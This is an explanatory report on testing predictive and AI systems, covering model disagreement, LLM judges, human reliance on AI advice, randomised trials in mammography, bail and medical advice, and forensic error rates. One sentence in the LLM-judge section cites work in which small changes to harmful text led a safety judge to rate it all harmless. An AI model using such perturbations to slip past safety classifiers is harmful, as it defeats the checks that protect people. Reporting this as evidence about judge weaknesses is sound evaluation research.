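Models that classify medical images produce similar conflicts. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each model design on each dataset, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. In their main experiments, the share of images on which at least one copy disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Statistical tests found almost no significant differences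 in accuracy among the copies, but that does not prove they were equally good. For one design, accuracy on breast ultrasound varied by up to 16 percentage points, so the test set was probably too small to reveal some real differences.

The same study shows why an update needs its own consistency test. Moving from a smaller to a larger version of one design barely changed average accuracy on chest X-rays, from 83.0% to 82.8%. But for about 5% of the images, the 50 copies agreed unanimously under one version and not the other. Researchers call changes in individual predictions between versions "prediction churn". *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) applies the idea to resume screening in which one agent represents the employer and another the applicant.

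### Retraining on slightly different data

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked at typical retraining instead of worst cases. They imitated the collection of new training data by drawing random cases from the original set, with repeats allowed. They trained 101 models this way and applied all of them to the same test cases. If B₀ models say no about a case and B₁ say yes, out of B in total, its self-consistency is

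1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ [B(B − 1)].

The agreement score for a case is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. On the COMPAS data, about half of the cases scored below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority on each of those cases. For nearly a quarter of all cases, the models split almost evenly, so the prediction was close to a coin flip. On average, the models' error rates differed little between racial groups, so a fairness check that compared only those rates would not have revealed the disagreement.

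The two studies of COMPAS data report different results on race because they measured different things. Cooper and colleagues found almost the same pattern of self-consistency in both racial groups. Marx and colleagues found that 72.9% of African-American defendants had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants, but they were predicting a different outcome, violent rearrest, and searched for the models that disagreed most. Their figures show how much a developer's choice of model could affect each group, whereas self-consistency measures the effect of ordinary retraining.

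### Is the result arbitrary for the person affected?

If a random seed determines whether the agency investigates a claimant, the agency cannot point to anything about her that explains the difference in outcome. It could have used another model that was equally defensible by the agency's own measure of success and not investigated her. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adds that people subject to decisions in law and medicine often have no equivalent alternative, whereas someone refused a loan may be able to try another lender. Updating a model can also make earlier advice worthless, for example if a borrower pays off a debt because the old model counted it heavily, but the new one does not.

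One reply is that any threshold is arbitrary near its edge. A student who misses the pass mark by one point can make a similar complaint about an exam marked by hand. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports results that fit this reply. A grading model called Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of cases over five runs of one test, and all of those cases had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. But the reply does not cover a person whom one model puts at 9.3% and another at 40%, because whether she is near the edge depends on which model the agency uses. A pass mark is also public and the same for everyone, so people can prepare for it and argue about it.

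Another reply is that conflicting models may not affect the decision if a person makes it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and admissions officers saw the score from one of them, chosen at random. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the 95% interval extends to about 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a meaningful effect remains possible. Officers also read whole applications and used no cutoff, so the result is weak evidence about systems that send claims to investigators automatically.

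### What the remedies cost

The easiest way to make results repeatable is to fix the random seed and the software version. This helps anyone who later reruns a case from stored records, but the claimant's result still depends on the seed the developer happened to pick. Keeping an old version also means giving up improvements, and a customer who uses a model on a vendor's servers may not be able to prevent updates.

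Averaging many models makes each result depend less on any one of them. But the agency has to train and run them all, and chance still decides a claim when 101 models split 51 to 50 on it.

Cooper and colleagues therefore let the combined model abstain when self-consistency is low. On a standard dataset for predicting income, single models misclassified 17% of people. The combined model misclassified 8% of the people it didn't abstain on. For the people it did abstain on, single models had an error rate close to 40%. But at the researchers' chosen cutoff of 0.75, the combined model would abstain on almost half of the COMPAS cases, and someone else would have to decide them. Averaging in two stages reduced abstentions but raised the error rate on the income data to 14%. Abstention rates can also differ between groups, so one group may wait longer for a decision.

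Marx and colleagues suggest that organisations consider giving people the favourable result when models disagree. Suppose the agency investigates a claim only if two screens both flag it, each with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. If the screens' mistakes were independent, they would together flag 95 honest claimants, compared with 950 for a single screen, but would catch 320 frauds rather than 400. Real screens make some of the same mistakes, so the drop in false flags would be smaller.

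Even with these remedies, a prediction can be wrong. In the medical imaging study, all 50 copies of a model sometimes agreed on the wrong diagnosis.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, and an inconsistent judge weakens any validation that relies on it. Suppose two systems are right in 95% and 90% of cases, and the judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 10% of cases. The measured accuracies are 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to four, and testers need about three times as many cases to detect it.

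Some models used as judges vary noticeably when they judge the same case twice. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a language model called Luna judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71, or 87%. Other judges look steadier. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models, which scored three diagnoses 30 times each. The standard deviation of the scores averaged about 10% of the mean, and all three models ranked the same system first. Three diagnoses are a small sample, but the agreement on rankings suggests that a jury can support broad comparisons between systems.

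Repeating a judgement can average out random errors but cannot remove a bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements, mostly comparisons of two answers, from 21 models. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one position, first or second, about 69% of the time when the researchers showed each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias. On questions with objectively correct answers, agreement with the answer key (kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across models.

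Norman and colleagues also report that 85% agreement with human preferences on one benchmark corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance would explain only part of it if the three possible answers (first, second or tie) were equally common. Chance agreement would then be one third, and kappa would be about 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out cases that people called ties, which may account for much of the difference between 0.78 and 0.48.

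Agreement with human raters is a limited test of an LLM judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often validate LLM judges against human ratings that are themselves inconsistent or poorly defined. On one widely used set of summaries, researchers gave the judges different definitions of "fluency" and different rating scales from those the human raters had used. The paper also cites work in which small changes to harmful text led a safety judge to classify all of it as harmless.

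Using several judges exposes disagreement but does not show which judge is right. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used three language models to assess resumes and create a reference standard, and at least one model disagreed with the others on 39% of the resumes. The same screening tool could therefore get a noticeably different accuracy score depending on which of the three it was tested against. Norman and colleagues recommend that testers run a judge at least three times, swap the order of the answers, correct agreement for chance and use at least two benchmarks. For a hiring tool, testers would still need evidence that the judge's criteria for a good applicant match what the job requires.

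## Does using the system lead to better decisions?

A score can be valid, accurate and repeatable without improving the decisions of the staff who see it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that accurate prediction does not show that using the scores to allocate opportunities will improve outcomes. Whether outcomes improve depends on how people and institutions respond to the scores.

### What people do with the output

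In its test, the benefits agency's screen flagged 400 fraudulent claims and 950 honest ones. Suppose caseworkers must approve each flag before the agency stops a payment. The results then depend on how they handle the flags, even though the model's accuracy stays the same. If they approve every flag without looking, they stop all 400 frauds and wrongly cut off 950 people. If they dismiss 80% of the false flags and 25% of the correct ones, they stop 300 frauds and wrongly cut off 190 people. If they are short of time and dismiss half the flags at random, they stop 200 frauds and wrongly cut off 475 people.

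People often defer to software when it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions incorrect. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

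Software can also lead to worse decisions when it fails to flag a problem. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI. Training may not prevent such errors. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them bad advice. The experiment had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

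People can also benefit little from good advice. In a randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

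### Choosing a comparison

Testers can evaluate the model, a person using it or the whole service around them, and each needs a different comparison.

| What testers evaluate | What they compare it with | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A reference standard, and ideally unaided people on the same cases | The output is accurate for such cases |
| A person using the model | Similar people deciding similar cases without it | Access to the model improves decisions |
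| The whole service | The service as it would otherwise run | The new arrangement leads to better outcomes |

In the review *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) divides research on AI in criminal courts into studies of predictive validity, studies comparing AI with human judgement, and studies of judges using AI. Dyevre concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

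A comparison of results before and after an organisation adopts a model is easy to make but hard to interpret. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The doctors may have lost some skill, or the mix of patients may have changed. Random assignment avoids this problem because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what is being tested.

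### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, after a first look, turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.

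The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of interval cancers come from *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

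| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading met this criterion. ecancer reported that AI reduces these cancers by 12%, but the trial didn't establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also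 includes no change. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers at screening is much stronger. It found 76 more, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may be dangerous tumours that the radiologists caught early, in which case the next screening round should find fewer cancers. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

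Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this increase cannot settle the question either. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, so finding a harmless tumour also raises it.

The radiologists' ability to overrule the software was important. Transpara marked 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have added nearly 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the group screened with Transpara.

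### A risk score for judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age, criminal history and the current charge to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected half of the hearings to include the scores and recommendation.

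*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases. Judges required it in 25% of cases without the recommendation and 26% with it. Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from 70% to 76% of cases, but did not make their decisions measurably more accurate.

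Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature, a problem called selective labels. Random assignment avoids this problem when the aim is only to compare two error rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and an unknown number N in each would stay out of trouble if released on a signature.

| | Without the score | With the score |
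|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, got into trouble | 140 | 130 |
| Of these, stayed out of trouble | 560 | 590 |
| Needlessly required to post bail | N − 560 | N − 590 |
| Total errors | N − 420 | N − 460 |

In this invented example, the score prevents 40 errors per 1,000 people, whatever N is. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups, so it cancels out. The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. In the actual trial, the difference in error rates was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

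The researchers also estimated how the formula would have done without a judge. Because no group in the trial used the formula alone, they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, they found that the formula would have required bail needlessly more often than the judges did. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model given the same facts.

In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the scores moderately changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature release when the court had the score, compared with 58% when it did not. But 28% of all people in the group with scores were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court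 dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely explanations. First, people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates, so the score may have been a poor predictor in Dane County. Second, they estimate that requiring bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If that is right, even a perfect score could have done little to reduce crime through bail decisions. Testing the score's accuracy could have revealed the first problem but not the second.

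### Medical advice from a language model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make medical decisions without a professional's help. Each of 1,298 UK adults imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

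The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |

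People in the control group did better than those who used a model, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, which participants did 43% of the time overall. The models alone chose it 56% of the time on average.

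Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. On multiple-choice questions about the same medical conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but how well it did on each scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

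Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. The models' responses included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.3, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one. That would not explain why the control group did better. Participants also read about symptoms rather than experiencing them, and real patients might take more care or panic. The researchers collected the data in 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing details, but only another test with people would show whether their users make better decisions.

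### What a randomised trial leaves open

A randomised trial estimates the average effect of using a system, which may combine benefits for some people with harm to others. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than double reading did. It may have found 14 that double reading would have missed and missed none that double reading would have found, or those numbers may have been 20 and 6. The trial would give the same result in both cases, because each woman's mammogram was read in only one of the two ways. A good average also doesn't show that any particular mark the AI made on a mammogram was justified.

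Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer. In the bail study, the main error rate gives equal weight to needless bail and a missed offence, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried other weights. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured judges over the formula only if needless bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release.

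The effect may differ elsewhere. MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, in a country where few women are recalled. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* is based on 22,673 screenings on machines from three manufacturers. How staff use the software matters too. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI in other ways increased cancer detection by only 4–5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. Those studies mostly used different software, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the workflow.

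Software that will work without supervision needs its own tests, because a trial of supervised use does not show that it is safe alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and Jessie Gommers, the final report's first author, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. Sánchez cites a test of a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in 900 people without a specialist checking its results.

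### What trial reports should disclose

Readers need to know exactly what a trial tested to judge whether it applies to their own organisation. CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reports of randomised trials of AI systems, adds 14 items to the general medical checklist. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), researchers should state the algorithm's version, its intended users and the skills those users need. They should also describe which input data they accepted, how the software fitted into the setting, how people interacted with its output, and what errors it made.

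DECIDE-AI covers the earlier stage, when a small number of staff first use a system on real cases. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists DECIDE-AI's four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how people work with the system) and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, part of which appears in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers following it describe current practice as well as the system's place in the care pathway, so readers can tell what the system is being compared with.

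Trial reports follow CONSORT-AI fairly well, but with important gaps. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* examined 65 trials and found that the median report met 90% of the requirements. Reports often left out items such as the algorithm version, which a hospital needs in order to tell whether it is buying the product the researchers tested. A complete report can still describe a badly designed trial, but it makes the flaws easier to find.

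### Are trials too slow?

MASAI took nearly five years from first enrolment to final results. Developers may replace a model several times in that time, so critics can reasonably object that trials evaluate obsolete products. Organisations also do not always wait for the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would provide the score in all eligible cases from January 2020, four years before the final report found no benefit.

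Much of the delay comes from waiting for outcomes, so some trials can be much faster. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 responses in less than eight weeks. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly stops payments on 2% of claims and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. It would need about 10,800 claims with the screen and as many without it, which is just over two months' worth. Investigators would then have to re-examine only the stopped payments. Researchers can also plan to publish early results before the main outcome is known, as in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

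Staged rollout can catch some problems before a trial begins, so that researchers don't run the trial with a badly configured system. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, then ran it silently at 12 sites. The silent run revealed a distribution shift, and they had to adjust the threshold.

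A stepped-wedge trial is useful when an organisation intends to introduce a system at all its sites. Every site starts without the system and they switch over in random order, so researchers can compare sites that have switched with those still waiting. Sánchez describes such a trial at four stroke centres. Software that detected blocked arteries and alerted staff brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes, but the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. Because more sites use the system as time passes, researchers must also separate its effect from other changes over the same period, which is difficult with only four sites.

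The agency could also test a service instead of a single model version. It could compare its current process with one in which caseworkers see the latest screen's flags and must find independent evidence before stopping payments. The new process would allow updates to the screen that pass a fixed set of checks. The result would then apply to the process, including how the agency updates the screen, and would not expire with each new version. But a good average could hide one harmful update, so the agency should record which version produced each flag and look for sudden changes.

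Data from an old trial can also help evaluate a new model. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed Llama 3 using data from a trial that took place before the model existed. This method can give a range for how well a new model would do by itself, but it cannot predict how judges would respond to the model's advice. When an update changes what staff see or how much they trust the model, the agency needs a new test with staff.

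## What do test results say about one person's case?

Suppose the fraud screen flags a claimant whose pay changes from month to month. A trial may have shown that the screen improves decisions on average, but her caseworker has to decide one claim. In the agency's test, the screen flagged 10% of honest claims, and about 30% of its flags were correct. Both figures change a lot when the agency calculates them separately for people with irregular earnings.

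| | Irregular earnings | Other claimants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 1,000 | 8,500 | 9,500 |
| Honest claims flagged | 300 (30%) | 650 (7.6%) | 950 (10%) |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 (80%) | 360 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 36% | 30% |

The screen catches the same share of frauds in both groups, and fraud is about equally common in each. But honest people with irregular earnings are about four times as likely to be flagged as honest people in the other group. If the caseworker relies on the overall 30%, she will overestimate the chance of fraud among flagged people with earnings like this claimant's by a factor of two and a half.

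### The reference-class problem

The 12% figure seems more relevant than the 30%, because irregular earnings affect how well the screen works. But suppose the claimant also moved house last year, and 50% of the flags on people who moved are correct. She belongs to both groups, so it is unclear whether the caseworker should use 12% or 50%. The caseworker could look only at people with irregular earnings who also moved. If the test included only six flagged claims from such people, one of them fraudulent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct flags would run from 0.4% to 64%, which includes both figures.

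Every case belongs to many groups with different error rates, and the test results alone do not determine which group to use. This is called the reference-class problem. Narrower groups resemble the case more closely but contain fewer tested cases. The false positive rate is 10% for all honest claimants (interval 9.4% to 10.6%) and 30% for those with irregular earnings (27% to 33%). If the agency finds 20 honest claimants who share several more facts with her, and the screen flagged nine of them, the rate is 45%, with an interval of 23% to 68%. If the agency matches on every recorded fact, it will probably find no one to compare her with.

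There is no general rule for when to stop narrowing, but the agency should divide claims by facts that plausibly affect the screen's performance, and should choose those facts before it sees the results. Otherwise an official who wants to stop the payments can pick the 50% group, and the claimant's adviser can pick the 12% group.

Statisticians often combine the rate for a narrow group with the rate for a wider one. If the agency gives the wider group's 30% rate the weight of 40 cases and combines it with the nine flags among 20 similar people, the estimate is (9 + 12) ÷ (20 + 40), or 35%. The right weight depends on how much such small groups usually differ, which the agency can estimate only if it has results for many of them.

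Using the model's score instead of its flag doesn't avoid the problem. A score of 0.30 may be calibrated over all claims, so that 30% of claims with that score are fraudulent, even if the rate is only 12% for people with irregular earnings.

### One fingerprint, one examiner

Forensic scientists face this problem because courts ask them about a particular fingerprint, bullet or DNA sample. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method reliably in the case at hand.

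For validity as applied, PCAST wants test evidence that the examiner can use the method and records showing that the examiner did so. The examiner should also report the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, and show that the samples in the studies are relevant to the case. Smudged fingerprints may be falsely identified more often than clear ones, so an error rate measured on clear prints could be too low for a smudged one.

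PCAST rejects experience as a substitute for testing. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had made one error in 11 million cases, based on the only mistake it knew of. Examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases, so they cannot count their errors from casework. When the FBI's laboratory ran studies with known answers, it found error rates of roughly one in several hundred.

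The test of the fraud screen on 10,000 claims is evidence of foundational validity. To show validity as applied, the agency would need to confirm that it used the version it tested, that the claimant's file was complete, and that the test included enough people like her.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Validation in Forensic Science*, set out more detailed guidance for NIST, which published it as report IR 8589. They define validation as objective evidence that a method meets specified requirements for an intended use, following an ISO standard for laboratories, and give five principles:

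1. Validation is a continuing process. Laboratories should reassess a method's scope, performance and acceptability as data accumulate and the evidence they receive changes.
2. Laboratories should record test data in a way that lets users distinguish between different circumstances.
3. The data should cover the full range of circumstances in which the laboratory intends to use the method.
4. Reports of performance should include every relevant measure, with its uncertainty.
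5. Analysts should judge whether the method is suitable for each case, and report its performance and limitations together with the result.

The second principle affects the benefits agency most directly. Swofford and colleagues recommend keeping the output of each test, along with a description of the material. An agency that kept only the totals, 400 correct flags and 950 false ones, could not calculate the 12%.

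Under the fifth principle, the analyst first describes the material in the case, then examines the relevant test results and decides whether to use the method. The analyst reports the result with figures for how the method performs both in general and in similar circumstances. A court that is told only that a laboratory has accepted the method gets none of this information. Swofford and colleagues acknowledge that no laboratory can test every circumstance by itself, and suggest that laboratories pool their data.

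### Finding tests like the case at hand

Even pooled data will rarely contain the exact circumstances of a case. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Extracting Case-Specific Data from Validation Studies*, propose ordering the tests by difficulty and finding where the case belongs. An analyst then reports how many tests were harder than the case, how many were easier, and how well the method did in each group. Lund and Iyer demonstrated this on a public database of DNA mixtures, where difficulty depends on factors such as how much DNA a person contributed.

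The benefits agency could sort its 1,000 honest claims with irregular earnings by how many times each person's pay changed in a year. Suppose the claimant's pay changed seven times. The screen flagged 90 (45%) of the 200 people whose pay changed more often than hers and 210 (26%) of the other 800. If false flags become steadily more common as pay changes more often, the false-flag rate for people like her is between 26% and 45%, apart from sampling error. With more tests, the agency could narrow that range by comparing her only with people whose pay changed slightly more or less often than hers.

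This requires choosing what makes cases difficult instead of choosing a group. If moving house also causes false flags, ordering cases based only on pay will put hers in the wrong place.

It can also be hard to tell whether a case falls within the conditions a system was tested on. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial* describes a Californian case in which an analyst used STRmix, a program that interprets mixed DNA. An internal study based on the work of 31 laboratories had found the program reliable for mixtures from up to five people, provided that the person in question contributed at least 20% of the DNA. The analyst judged that the sample in the case came from five people. But in one study, analysts never recognised mixtures from six or more people as such. If the sample came from six people, none of the validation tests applied to it.

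### What a likelihood ratio adds

Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) illustrates this with results from a study of fingerprint examiners. Each ratio in the last row of the table is the first percentage in that column divided by the second.

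| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints from the same finger | 3,663 (61.4%) | 1,856 (31.1%) | 450 (7.5%) |
| Prints from different fingers | 6 (0.147%) | 455 (11.1%) | 3,622 (88.7%) |
| Ratio | 418 | 2.8 | 0.085 |

An examiner's "identification" was 418 times as common when the prints came from the same finger as when they did not. That does not make the odds 418 to 1 that a suspect left the print. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule for updating odds, a form of Bayes' rule:

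odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 1,000, the identification raises them to 418 to 1,000, a probability of 29%. If the odds are already even, the identification raises the probability to 99.8%. Lund and Iyer note that many people without statistical training confuse the two kinds of number.

The likelihood ratio of a fraud flag is the screen's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. It measures how much a flag changes the odds of fraud, separately from how common fraud was beforehand. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or 2.7, for people with irregular earnings and about 10.5 for everyone else. In the claimant's group, the odds of fraud before the flag are 50 to 1,000. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of about 133 to 1,000, which is a probability of 12%, as in the first table.

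Likelihood ratios also show how strongly an answer counts for or against a match, whatever the examiner calls it. In a study of firearms examiners that Lund and Iyer cite, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 1% of comparisons between cartridge cases from the same gun and 34% of those from different guns. An inconclusive result was therefore evidence against a match, by a factor of 33. Among the fingerprint examiners, an inconclusive result slightly favoured a match. Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives'*, cites an earlier warning by Swofford and colleagues that summary statistics lose information people need for sound inference.

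### The dispute over whose ratio it is

Many forensic scientists, especially in Europe, want experts to give courts a likelihood ratio that jurors can apply to their own prior odds. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) objected that Bayes' rule does not justify this, because the rule applies to someone updating a belief with their own likelihood ratio. An expert's ratio depends on the expert's choices, such as which other people could have left a print and which statistical model describes their prints, and a juror might reasonably choose differently. Lund and Iyer would still let experts report a ratio, but say they should show how much it varies under other reasonable assumptions.

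Morrison (2017), a forensic speech scientist, replied that their criticism was a straw man. Morrison argued that experts do not have to base a ratio on untested personal judgement, because they can calculate it from relevant data with a statistical model and then test the whole procedure. Morrison's example is a crime in which the offender and the suspect both have blond hair. The match has a ratio of 2 if half the people who could have committed the crime are blond, and 1,000 if one in 1,000 is. The expert must therefore tell the jury which population the calculation used, such as Stockholm's or Beijing's, and jurors can reject the ratio if they disagree with that choice. They can also use a more cautious value if the test results seem mediocre.

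Another reply, *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, says that nobody advocates accepting an expert's ratio without further consideration. That seems too strong, because Lund and Iyer's 2024 paper collects passages from the forensic literature that endorse or appear to support using the expert's ratio in place of one's own.

In the same paper, Lund and Iyer show why test data matter on either view. They imagine a juror who knows little about fingerprint examiners except that they have some skill. She first gives an "identification" a likelihood ratio of 4, then raises it to 358 after seeing the results in the table. Her ratio stays below 418 because the study was finite and she still allows for error. With only six false identifications, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.32%, which would put the ratio between about 190 and 1,100.

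All these figures are valid only if the study's fingerprints were like the one in court. Morrison also requires tests to reflect the conditions of the case. For the benefits agency, this requirement matters more than who should determine the ratio, because a flag's ratio is 2.7 or 10.5 depending on which claimants the agency counts as similar.

In one DNA case, the relevant error rate depended on how much of the sample the disputed DNA made up. Cybergenetics (2025), which makes the DNA program TrueAllele, describes a dispute over evidence from a gun and its magazine. In the program's validation study, people who had contributed 1–5% of a mixture wrongly got a likelihood ratio below 1 in 7 of 20 tests. At 5–10%, this happened in none of 17. The disputed DNA made up 5.9% of the sample from the gun but 2.4% of the sample from the magazine, so the two results belong to different groups. Pooling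 the groups gives an error rate of 19%, which doesn't describe either one. Even for the gun, 17 tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 16%.

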